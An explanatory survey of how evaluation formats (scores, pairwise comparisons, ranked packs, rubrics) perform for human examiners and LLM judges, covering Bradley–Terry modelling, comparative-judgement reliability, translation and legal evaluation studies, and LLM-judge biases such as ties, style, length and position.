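Shah and colleagues proved that, under standard models with normally distributed errors, collecting more answers reduces the squared error at the same rate for scores as for pairwise choices. This holds even though a whole-number score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two outputs. Which format is better therefore depends mainly on how noisy each kind of answer is.

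They measured this noise in seven tasks, with 100 crowd workers per task. The workers either gave numbers or chose the larger of two items, and the researchers converted the numbers into choices to compare the error rates. For the areas of circles, 6% of direct choices were wrong, compared with 17% of converted choices. For the pitch of piano notes, the rates were 20% and 29%. Direct choices had fewer errors or disagreements in six of the seven tasks. The exception was rating advertising taglines, where direct choices disagreed 44% of the time and converted choices 42%.

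This shows that people don't compare two items simply by scoring each and subtracting, but not that pairs are always more accurate once the evaluator combines the answers. With five workers per format, pairs roughly halved the squared error for distances between cities (0.168 against 0.330) but did slightly worse for counts of spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350).

Choosing was also quicker in all seven tasks, typically taking about half to two-thirds as long as scoring. But the workers who compared items gave one answer per pair, which may explain much of the difference. An earlier version of the study, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), recommends first trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

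### Separate sets have no common zero

Pairs, best-worst choices and rankings all show only relative strength. Multiplying the strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1 by ten leaves every probability in both models unchanged, so software has to fix the zero by convention, usually by making the average θ zero. If one judge ranks four excellent summaries and another ranks four terrible ones, both sets will then have an average of zero, and the best terrible summary may score higher than the worst excellent one.

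Comparisons between the sets solve this problem, and no amount of other data can replace them. Hajek and colleagues show that the error limit becomes infinite when the items fall into two groups that no judge ever compares. Weak links between items also increase the error. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case squared error grows at least with the cube of the number of items if judges compare them only along a chain (A with B, B with C, and so on), but with the square if judges compare every pair equally often.

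Such links are hard to make between answers to different questions, because a judge can't sensibly say whether a soup recipe is a better answer than an explanation of inflation. The unit of strength may also differ between questions, because a judge who is more decisive about recipes will spread the recipes' strengths further apart.

Fixed criteria can provide a common reference. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an evaluator can use yes/no verdicts on a list of criteria to work out which of two responses is better, but can't recover the verdicts from knowing only which response won. If one criterion requires a correct final answer and another requires supporting reasoning, we can't tell from response A beating response B whether A met both, one or neither.

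*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with criteria to evaluate rerankers, the programs that put search results in their final order. For each search query, an LLM judge reads documents ten at a time and scores them from −5 to +5. The method keeps only the score differences within each group and fits Bradley–Terry strengths to them. The judge then checks each document against five yes/no criteria, ranging from the easiest, being on topic, to the hardest, treating the topic in depth.

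A formula from item response theory, which researchers developed to score people who take tests, connects the two parts:

P(yes) = logistic[γ(τθ + α − β)]

Here θ is the document's Bradley–Terry strength among the results for its query. For each query, α shifts all the strengths to a common zero, and τ rescales them to a common unit. The parameter β is the difficulty of a criterion, and γ is how sharply that criterion separates strong documents from weak ones. Both β and γ are the same for every query, which puts the separate sets on one scale.

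For instance, the criterion that a document directly answers the question had a difficulty of 0.71. The model gives a document with an adjusted strength (τθ + α) of 0.71 an even chance of meeting that criterion on any query. The stretching factor τ ranged from 0.86 to 2.72 across the middle 90% of queries, so the same Bradley–Terry gap between two documents could become about three times as large an adjusted gap on one query as on another.

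The researchers compared the results with 7,080 grades from 46 paid annotators who didn't see the scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 with the original Bradley–Terry strengths to 0.795 after the adjustment. The adjustment never changes the order of documents within a query, so the improvement comes entirely from making scores comparable across queries.

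When annotators found one document useful and another not, the adjusted scores also ranked the useful one higher 91.0% of the time. The benchmarks' existing relevance labels did so 65.1% of the time, with ties counting as half. Schmidt and colleagues then used the adjusted scores and the existing labels separately to judge which of two rerankers was better. In 185 cases, only one of the two methods agreed with the annotators. The adjusted scores were the ones that agreed in 72.4% of those cases, compared with about 53% expected by chance.

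Some of this agreement arises because the annotators answered questions that resembled the criteria. A more independent check used grades from assessors at NIST, the US standards agency. Across two years of tests, the grades showed a statistically significant difference between the two rerankers in 51 pairs, and the new method ranked the higher-graded reranker first in all 51. Cohere, which sells two of the 14 rerankers in the study, funded it.

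In the same study, criteria without comparisons distinguished about as many pairs of rerankers as the full method, but left many documents tied. When three other LLM judges compared the two versions' top-ten lists, each preferred the full method's list in at least 80% of the queries where it had a preference. The method still needs criteria that mean the same thing for every query. Because the judge checks ten documents at a time against them, one document could affect the verdict on another.

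### Giving reliable judges more weight

Evaluators often combine verdicts from several LLM judges as if all were equally reliable. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a sensitivity γₖ for each judge k to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = logistic[γₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

When the strengths (θ) of two items differ by 1, a judge with a sensitivity of 2 picks the stronger item 88% of the time, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A judge with a sensitivity of 0 picks at random. The model estimates the judges' sensitivities and the items' strengths together, without needing a set of correct answers. Judges whose choices follow the shared ranking more consistently have more influence on it.

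Combining the judges' verdicts without accounting for their different sensitivities can distort the estimated strengths. Suppose A, B and C are each one unit of θ apart, and two judges with sensitivities of 4 and 0.25 make equal numbers of comparisons. In the combined data, A beats B 77% of the time, and B beats C equally often. From these two rates, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 92% of the time, but the actual rate is 81%, so no single set of strengths fits all three results.

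More data can make this worse, because the error bars shrink around the wrong values. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the ordinary model's 95% intervals contained the true strengths less often as the number of comparisons grew. The model with judge sensitivities produced narrower intervals that still contained the true strengths close to 95% of the time. The test favoured this model, because the simulated judges followed it exactly.

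Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, apply a similar model to the probabilities that LLM judges assign to each item winning, instead of just their verdicts. To reduce position bias, they average each judge's probabilities over both orders of the pair. They show that fitting one ordinary Bradley–Terry model to all the judges' probabilities is the same as averaging the judges first, so it can't account for differences in the judges' reliability.

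Their version instead divides the difference in strength by a separate number for each judge, which is larger for noisier judges. On standard tests of machine-written text, it consistently beat methods that average the judges. Its estimates of each judge's reliability also correlated strongly with a separate check, the share of three-item groups in which the judge's preferences form a cycle. With only one judge, the extra number is unnecessary because rescaling the strengths would have the same effect.

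In both models, reliability means agreement with a ranking estimated from the judges' own judgments. If most judges prefer longer answers, one who consistently picks the longer answer may get more weight than an unusual judge who notices factual errors.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give an example with three answers to a programming question. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. An expert prefers A to B with probability 62%, and two general judges each do so with probability 15%. The average is 31%, so B ranks above A. Giving each judge a different sensitivity can't correct this, because sensitivity changes only how strongly a judge follows the common ranking, and the expert's ranking has a different order.

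Yu and colleagues therefore add a term for systematic disagreement between judges. In tests on four real datasets, their model predicted new comparisons better than models that combined all the judges or let them differ only in sensitivity. In the programming example, the method still ranks B first for the panel, but it also shows that the expert prefers A. An evaluator who wants working code would have to decide to follow the expert.

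## Choosing a format for human judges

Much of the evidence on how people handle different judgment formats comes from schools and exam boards. A national exam produces too many essays for one examiner to read, so several examiners share the marking, and some are stricter than others. In comparative judgement, judges compare pairs of students' work instead of giving marks, and the results are usually turned into scores with the Bradley–Terry model.

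### How strictness cancels

Suppose essay A deserves 7 out of 10 and essay B deserves 6. If A goes to a strict examiner who takes two points off every essay, and B goes to a more typical examiner, A gets 5 and B gets 6, so the worse essay gets the higher mark. If the strict examiner had compared the two, A would have won, because both would have lost the same two points. *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement* gives this as a reason for asking assessors only which piece of work is better.

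To see how much this can help, treat a mark as the sum of the essay's quality, the examiner's strictness and a random error. Let σₛ be the standard deviation of strictness across examiners and σₑ that of the random errors. The difference between the marks of two essays then has an error variance of:

- 2σₛ² + 2σₑ² if two examiners mark one essay each
- 2σₑ² if one examiner marks both

Using one examiner for both essays cancels that examiner's strictness out of the comparison. If strictness varies between examiners as much as random error varies between marks (σₛ = σₑ), this halves the variance of the difference between the two marks, as doubling the number of marks would. Strictness also cancels when one examiner ranks a pack of essays, or when one examiner marks a batch and the evaluator uses only the differences within it.

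There is nothing to cancel when every judge sees every item. If both examiners mark both essays, A averages 6 and B averages 5, which is the right order. Cancelling also doesn't help when judges want different things. Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons and found low reliability for cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza, although each sample had appeared in more than 100 comparisons. This is probably because people like different foods. A preference that all judges share, such as one for longer essays, doesn't cancel either.

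It is less clear that putting two essays side by side helps in any other way. Benton and Gallacher tested this in 2018 by turning examiners' ordinary marks into artificial comparisons and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to them. The resulting scores predicted results on a related exam as well as scores from real comparisons did. They concluded that the benefit comes from combining many judgments in a statistical model. This fits the arithmetic above, since subtracting one of an examiner's marks from another also cancels out that examiner's strictness. Tom Bramley describes the study in the editorial of Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Research Matters Issue 33* (2022).

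In the same issue, Tim Gill found that individual comparisons derived from marks predicted other exam results better than direct comparisons did, though in only four studies. That may be because marks are better at predicting other marks. Shah and colleagues' crowd workers, by contrast, did better with direct comparisons in six of seven tasks. Trained examiners with a detailed mark scheme may gain less from direct comparisons than crowd workers estimating the area of a circle.

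### How many comparisons an essay needs

Researchers usually report the reliability of comparative judgement as scale separation reliability:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD² is the variance of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If SD² is 4 and MSE is 1, the SSR is 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of the variance reflects real differences.

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 49 assessments. It found that each piece of work needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Each comparison involves two pieces of work, so 100 essays need 500 to 700 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90. Experts and students judging their peers were more likely than novices to reach the point where further comparisons add little.

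Kinnear and colleagues recommend collecting at least ten times as many comparisons as there are items, or 1,000 comparisons for 100 essays. Because each comparison involves two items, each item appears in 20 comparisons on average, twice Verhavert's minimum of 10 per item. They also aim for a higher SSR, 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

Kinnear and colleagues raised the target because SSR tends to be higher than split-half reliability, which they calculated by splitting the judges at random. The median was 0.91 for SSR and 0.79 for split halves. Part of the gap arises because each half has only half the data. To make a fairer comparison, they also calculated SSR from one half of the judges. When this SSR was above 0.8, the two halves' scores correlated above 0.7 in 32 of 35 datasets.

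These figures are rough guides, because the number of comparisons per item explained only 28% of the variation in SSR between datasets. An evaluator working with unfamiliar material could also collect enough comparisons to measure split-half reliability, as Kinnear and colleagues advise for new kinds of study.

### Why adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Adaptive comparative judgement uses the results so far to pair essays that seem close in quality, because comparisons with a predictable winner add little information. Its advocates say it reaches high reliability with fewer comparisons. But early results that are due to chance also affect the later pairings, and this inflates the reported reliability.

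Imagine 40 equally good essays and judges who choose at random. The true reliability is zero, since there are no differences to find. An extreme version of adaptive pairing would work like this:

1. The first round has 20 comparisons, which produce 20 winners and 20 losers by luck.
2. The algorithm treats the winners as better. From then on, it pairs winners with winners and losers with losers.
3. The first-round winners have a record of 20–0 against the losers, and no later comparison can correct it. The Bradley–Terry model interprets this as an enormous gap in quality.
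4. Luck in the second round splits each group again, and the scores spread further apart.
5. The SSR formula treats this spread as real. With random pairing, SD² would be about the same as MSE, and SSR would be close to zero. If adaptive pairing stretches SD² to five times MSE, SSR becomes 0.8.

Random pairing would correct the early luck. Over nine more rounds, about 92 of the 180 new comparisons would match a first-round winner with a first-round loser, and each side would win about half. The winners' record against the losers would go from 20–0 to about 66–46, and more rounds would bring it closer to even.

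Real algorithms don't separate the groups so completely, but the effect can still be large. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated adaptive studies and got SSR values above 0.8 from random data. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that Swiss tournaments, which pair items with similar records, cause the same problem. Current methods of pulling extreme scores towards the middle don't remove the problem.

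Real studies show the expected pattern. Among datasets with fewer than 52 comparisons per item in Kinnear and colleagues' collection, the average SSR was 0.92 for the 19 adaptive datasets and 0.85 for the 32 non-adaptive ones. These datasets involved different material, so adaptive pairing may not explain the whole gap.

An adaptive study may still order the essays well, but its SSR is poor evidence of this. Splitting the judges into halves afterwards isn't an independent test either, because each half's choices helped select the pairs that the other half saw. It is safer to give new judges randomly chosen pairs and check how well the study's scores predict their choices.

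### Packs of scripts against pairs

In 2005, Bramley proposed that examiners rank scripts in packs, instead of comparing pairs, to keep grades consistent from year to year. Each pack mixes scripts from two years' exams with the marks removed, and the rankings show which mark on the new exam represents the same standard as a given mark on the old one. Gill, Bramley and Black tried the method in 2007 on English scripts from the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16.

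*Research Matters* brings together 20 later studies by the exam board OCR, some using pairs and others using packs of four, six or eight. Software timed the judges. Depending on the study, the average time was 2.8 to 8.8 minutes for a pair and 8.4 to 16.9 minutes for a pack of four. As a rough rule, time rose with the number of decisions, counting one decision for a pair, three for a pack of four and seven for a pack of eight. Judges made about 11 decisions an hour.

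The theoretical advantage of rankings in the previous section assumed that cost depends only on how many items a judge reads. By that measure, a pack of four costs as much as two pairs. In OCR's studies, it cost about as much as three, which reduces the advantage:

| Scripts in pack | Time, in pairs | Information, in pairs | Gain per hour | Increase in error that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
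| 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 28% | 13% |
| 6 | 5 | 7.1 | 42% | 19% |
| 8 | 7 | 10.6 | 51% | 23% |

The information column uses the Plackett–Luce model for scripts of nearly equal quality. The last column shows how much larger the standard deviation of a judge's errors could be than with pairs before the advantage disappeared. For packs of four, it could be 13% larger, or 38% larger if only reading is counted.

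Two of OCR's studies come close to a direct test of pairs against packs, though they didn't hold judging time constant. For the same GCSE English paper, 13 judges compared 999 pairs, and 8 judges ranked 169 packs of four. The suggested grade boundaries were within one mark of each other at the two higher grades studied and within two marks at the two lower ones. The packs took 46.5 hours. OCR's three studies of this kind with pairs took between 71.6 and 139 hours each, and their estimates of grade boundaries were slightly less precise on average. This favours packs, though there was only one such study with packs and the judges were different.

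The advantage is less clear in the OCR designs where most scripts appeared in only one pair or pack. Studies took 21.4 hours on average with packs and 32.5 hours with pairs. However, pairs gave a more precise estimate of the overall difference in difficulty between two exams, with a standard error of 1.53% of the maximum mark, against 1.92% for packs. Halving a standard error takes about four times as much work, so the two formats gave almost the same precision per hour. This calculation is rough because the subjects differed and the timings covered more studies than the standard errors did.

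Judging time may rise with pack size partly because examiners don't judge as quickly and holistically as the method intends. In one study, ten judges thought aloud while ranking packs of four physical education scripts, two from each of two years. Some marked the answers again and added up the marks. Six looked at both scripts from one year before turning to the other year's, which made it easier to use the mark scheme. One started with a different script each time, because always starting with script A tended to result in ranking it first.

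Judges can also rank larger packs. In *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*, Walland (2022) had 15 English examiners each judge 100 pairs of essays and eight packs of ten. If people ranked ten essays as accurately as they compared two, the eight packs would give about as much information as 113 pairs. But a judge who forgets the third essay by the time they reach the ninth won't be as accurate, and recorded times don't measure that loss of accuracy. The other essays in a pack can also change how a judge sees any two.

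Neither pairs nor packs suit every kind of exam. In experiments described in *Research Matters*, judges treated a blank answer as worse than a wrong one, although both would normally earn no marks. Judges also have to allow for one year's questions being harder than another's. *The Accuracy and Validity of the Simplified Pairs Method of Comparative Judgement* compared judges' estimates of how much exams differed in difficulty with a statistical benchmark. The estimates were close to the benchmark in mathematics but not in science.

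### Words, sentences and translations

Short texts take much less time to read. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowd workers judge the same words and phrases in two ways, by rating them and by making best-worst choices from sets of four. With the same total number of responses, split-half reliability was about 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. An evaluator would need roughly two to four times as many ratings to raise reliability from 0.95 to 0.98. However, the same number of responses doesn't mean the same amount of time, because each best-worst response required a worker to read four terms and give two answers.

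In *RankME*, by Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), people score machine-written texts relative to one another on a continuous scale. The researchers found the results more reliable and consistent than those of traditional ratings. Because the method changes both the scale and the number of texts shown at once, the improvement may not come entirely from showing texts side by side.

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have switched formats several times. According to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the field's main annual competition began with five-point scores, moved to ranking five translations at a time, and then adopted scores from 0 to 100. More recently, it has asked professional annotators to mark the type and severity of each error, and has calculated a score from the errors.

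Song and colleagues tested whether annotators do this better with two translations in view. They used 377 passages translated from Chinese to English and 104 from English to German, and chose pairs of translation systems of similar quality. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three formats:

- marking errors in one translation at a time
- marking errors in two translations side by side
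- choosing the better of two translations, or calling them about the same, without marking errors

Annotators marked errors much more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When both translations from Chinese contained the same error, annotators marked it the same way in 27% of cases if they worked on one translation at a time, and in 68% if they saw the two together. For German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%. Consistency also improved by about 20 percentage points between translations that the annotators had never seen side by side, perhaps because the format made them more alert to errors.

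The side-by-side format produced these gains by keeping annotators from missing an error in one translation that they had noticed in the other. Such oversights lead to different scores for translations with the same errors. For translations from Chinese, annotators gave two translations the same score 7% of the time when they marked them separately and 17% of the time when they marked them together. Differences in strictness can't explain the gains. Even in the single format, the same three people judged all the translations of a document, so a strict annotator was strict with every system.

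Agreement between annotators on which translation was better improved less. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22 for Chinese and 0.23 for German in the single format. It rose to 0.25 and 0.36 when annotators marked errors side by side, and was 0.24 for both languages when they chose without marking errors. The order of the formats may also have affected the results, because the annotators marked single translations in 2023 and worked side by side in 2024.

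The format hardly affected how the systems ranked. All three formats put the same system ahead in each of the five Chinese pairs. They disagreed on one German pair, where choosing the better translation without marking errors reversed the order, but not by a significant margin. This format cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations, which makes it attractive when nobody needs a list of errors. But in the side-by-side formats, annotators agreed most on the shortest passages, so the benefit may shrink as texts get longer.

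### Lawyers comparing long answers

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judging in pairs on 30 tasks from legal practice, such as revising a clause in a client's favour or drafting questions for a first client interview. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The judges were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience.

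For each task, a lawyer received three answers, one from each level. On some tasks, the lawyer scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written by legal experts. On others, the lawyer compared the answers in pairs. No lawyer used both formats on the same task, so the study doesn't show how the same person would judge the same answers in each format.

In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put that answer ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The gap was much larger when the researchers combined all the judgments for each task. The average rank correlation with the intended order was then 0.908 for pairs and 0.150 for rubrics.

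Combining judgments improved the pairwise results because about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task, so the majority was dependable even though each lawyer was only modestly accurate. Adding judges can't improve rubric results in this way if the criteria don't separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

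Judges were also faster with pairs, taking a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two answers and 4.7 minutes to score one with a rubric. At those rates, judging three answers takes about 6 minutes with three paired comparisons and 14 minutes with rubrics. Pairs are probably faster partly because judges reread answers they have already seen, since each answer appears in two of the three pairs.

With pairs, the lawyers could rely on their overall impression, but they judged single answers using a rubric that specified what to look for. Nobody gave a single answer an overall score, so the advantage of pairs may come from the freedom to judge the whole answer rather than from seeing two answers together. A rubric that matched the intended differences more closely might also have done better.

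Length also complicates the result, because the higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the worse answer in 300 pairs with a version longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge those pairs again. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

They separated the effect of length from everything else with a simple model:

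- before the change: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
- after the change: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Here L is the advantage of being longer, and Q is the advantage from all other differences. Solving the equations gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. On this estimate, the excellent answer would win only 57% of comparisons if both answers were equally long. The 95% interval for Q is wide, from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

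This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions and risks. The model also assumes that rewriting the weaker answer changed nothing except its length. Still, an evaluator who relied on the original results would have overestimated how well the lawyers could recognise quality apart from length. The follow-up used only pairs, so we don't know whether rubric scores would have changed as much.

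### Short texts, long texts and expert work

For words, phrases and single sentences, best-worst choices from sets of four are a good starting point, and the extra reading takes only seconds. Pairs are simpler when there are only two systems to compare. For finding errors in translations, showing judges two translations at once and asking for the errors in each gives more consistent results than showing one.

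For essays and other long texts, the choice of format depends first on whether all the judges can read all the items. If they can, ordinary marks may work as well as comparisons, because differences in strictness average out. If they can't, relative judgments are safer. At OCR's pace, the 1,000 pairs that Kinnear and colleagues recommend for 100 essays would take about 91 hours. In theory, 261 packs of four would provide the same information in about 71 hours, but the evidence isn't strong enough to count on that saving. An evaluator could test it by giving similar judges equal time with pairs and with packs, then checking both sets of scores against an independent measure of quality.

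For expert work, pairwise comparisons quickly show which of two answers professionals prefer, but not whether either is good enough to send to a client. A law firm choosing between two AI systems could have its lawyers compare answers of similar length, then use a rubric on a smaller sample to check for missing clauses and invented cases.

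## Choosing a format for LLM judges

Comparisons help groups of human examiners partly because each examiner's strictness cancels out. An LLM judge gains less from this, since one model can score every item, but format still matters for other reasons. Models tend to give many answers the same score, and when they choose between two answers, the order and style of the answers can affect the choice. Models can also read far more at once than a person can, so they can judge longer lists.

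### The same models in different formats

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested four models from 2024 as judges on two sets of answer pairs, RewardBench and MT-Bench, with labels showing which answer people prefer. In single scoring, the judge gave each answer a score from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher score won. In pairwise comparison, the judge saw each pair in both orders. A correct pick earned one point and a tie half a point.

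The table shows each judge's accuracy with the better of two prompts, one of which asked for an explanation before the verdict.

| Judge | RewardBench, scores | RewardBench, pairs | MT-Bench, scores | MT-Bench, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 90.5% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 74.2% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 69.7% | 81.6% | 75.4% |

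GPT-4o, by far the strongest of the four models, did better with pairs, while the small models did better with scores. On MT-Bench, the gap was slight for two of the small models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of a second answer.

Scoring two answers one at a time takes two calls to the model, and so does comparing them in both orders. For ten answers, scoring takes ten calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90.

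### Why the mean beats the most likely score

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, including each digit from 1 to 9. Most evaluators keep only the most likely digit. They could instead take the mean by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose a judge gives answer A a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of an 8, and gives answer B a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie. The means, 7.45 for A and 6.55 for B, show that the judge leans towards A.

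Wang and colleagues found the mean score more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt, format and test set. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers without giving an explanation, using the mean raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. Ties account for nearly all of this gain. The most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. The mean was right on 72% of those pairs, which adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points.

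When GPT-4o scored outputs on a finer scale, from 1 to 99, its most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%.

Asking the judge to write an explanation before scoring often made its scores less useful. After writing an explanation, a model usually puts most of the probability on one score. On RewardBench, the spread of GPT-4o's score probabilities averaged 0.039 of the scale with an explanation and 0.103 without one. Dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's mean scores from 72.7% to 79.3%.

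Small models still needed explanations to choose between two answers. Without one, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench pairs fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, worse than guessing. The researchers tried only one explanation prompt per format, so a better prompt might change these results.

For lists, which were tested only with GPT-4o, the mean was about as accurate as the most likely ranking. But the mean had a lower squared error because it could express degrees of confidence, recording a slight preference as slight.

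### When the scale has enough grades

Search engines use judges to decide which documents answer a query. Early studies found that language models did this better by ranking documents than by scoring them, but many of those studies allowed only two scores, relevant or not relevant. *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with scales of up to 11 grades.

They measured quality with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a ranking for putting relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. These are GPT-4o's averages over ten public test sets:

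| Format | Mean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Scoring, 2 grades | 0.527 |
| Scoring, 3 grades | 0.558 |
| Scoring, 5 grades | 0.568 |
| Scoring, 7 grades | 0.574 |
| Scoring, 11 grades | 0.571 |
| Ranking | 0.585 |

Scoring trailed ranking by 0.058 with two grades and by 0.011 with seven, and using more than seven brought no further gain. With only two grades, many documents tie, and the judge cannot show which of two relevant documents is more relevant.

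Godfrey and colleagues then compared 11-grade scoring with ranking for four models on each of the ten test sets. Ranking was significantly better in 9 of the 40 cases, all of them on the same three test sets. But the models may have seen the public test sets in training. On two private sets of tax and accounting documents, with relevance labels newer than any of the models' training data, ranking was significantly better for every model, though usually by a small margin.

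Ranking also used about 3.4 times as much text, because the model had to process the same documents more than once. For a large collection, an evaluator might reasonably accept slightly worse results from scoring.

### Preferences that ties hide

Ties do more harm in best-of-N selection, where a system writes several answers to a prompt and a judge picks one to show the user. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and tied the two answers in 67% of pairs from the same prompt. Picking the top-scoring answer, with ties broken at random, achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would.

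The usual check, which measures correlation across all the answers, would have missed this. On that check, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of that came from prompts on which all four answers were good or all four were bad. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers. In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score when rating them separately, although their reference scores differed. In the paired comparison, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% where the reference scores were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. The prompt allowed ties but discouraged them, which may explain why GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner. It doesn't explain why GPT-5 was usually right, so the model could evidently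 tell apart many answers that it had scored the same.

In a smaller test, judges were worse at picking the best of four answers when they compared all six pairs than when they scored the answers. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement with pairs and 26.2% with scores. GPT-5 achieved 68.6% with pairs and 79.8% with scores, and comparing pairs used about twice as much text. These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's result with scores was far above the 21% in the main test, so the exact figures may not be reliable. The results still show that an advantage in judging separate pairs may not carry over to choosing from four answers.

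An evaluator can also break ties by scoring each answer several times and averaging the scores, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the new winners were evidently wrong. Changing the judge made a bigger difference. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, single scores from GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible improvement, compared with 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

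### Preferences that style can flip

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that irrelevant features swayed LLM judges more often when they compared answers in pairs than when they scored each answer separately. The researchers first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep the content unchanged, including any mistakes. When the judges compared the answers again, they switched to the rewritten one about 35% of the time, while preferences inferred from single scores switched about 9% of the time. The researchers use the term "distracted evaluation" for cases where a judge responds to a feature unrelated to the criterion it was told to apply.

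In another test, the judges had to consider only whether the answers followed the formatting instructions in the prompt. Both answers followed all of them, so they were equally good on that criterion. The judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

These results are compatible with Landesberg's, because pairs magnify small differences of every kind. Suppose a judge forms a precise impression of each answer but has to report a whole number:

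| | Impression of A | Impression of B | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 7.3 | 7.1 | 7 and 7 | A |
| B rewritten to sound confident | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7 and 7 | B |

If A really is slightly better, the scores don't reflect the real difference in the first row or the irrelevant one in the second, while the choice reflects both. A low flip rate can therefore mean that the format misses real differences.

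Rounding is only part of the explanation. Tripathi and colleagues also compared answers that followed every instruction with answers that broke one, two or three. The judge usually identified the better answer in both formats. When they made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy hardly changed with scoring but fell sharply with pairwise comparison, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. The scores were precise enough to reflect the broken instructions, so tone must have influenced the judge more when it saw the answers side by side.

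A developer could exploit pairwise judging by making a chatbot's answers more assertive. When researchers did this with three low-ranked chatbots, the chatbots climbed much further in a ranking based on pairs than in one based on scores.

The four judges in this study were small and mid-sized open models, and stronger ones may be less influenced by style. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for longer, more elaborate answers in cheap models but none in frontier models. An evaluator can check a particular judge by rewriting some losing answers in a more confident tone and counting how many then win.

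If the judge passes, pairs are a good way to choose between two answers of similar quality. If it fails, or if developers might tune their systems to its judgments, scores are safer. Scores are also better when the criterion is a list of requirements that an answer either meets or doesn't.

### Position bias

Swapping the order of two answers can't change which is better, so a judge whose verdict changes with the order must be wrong at least once. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, used this to test four LLM judges without needing correct answers. They had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, and 57% after the researchers held every summary to about 10% of its article's length.

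Position bias then became the main problem. When the judges had to pick a winner and saw each pair in both orders, the share of pairs where they chose the same position both times ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). Choosing at random would give 50%.

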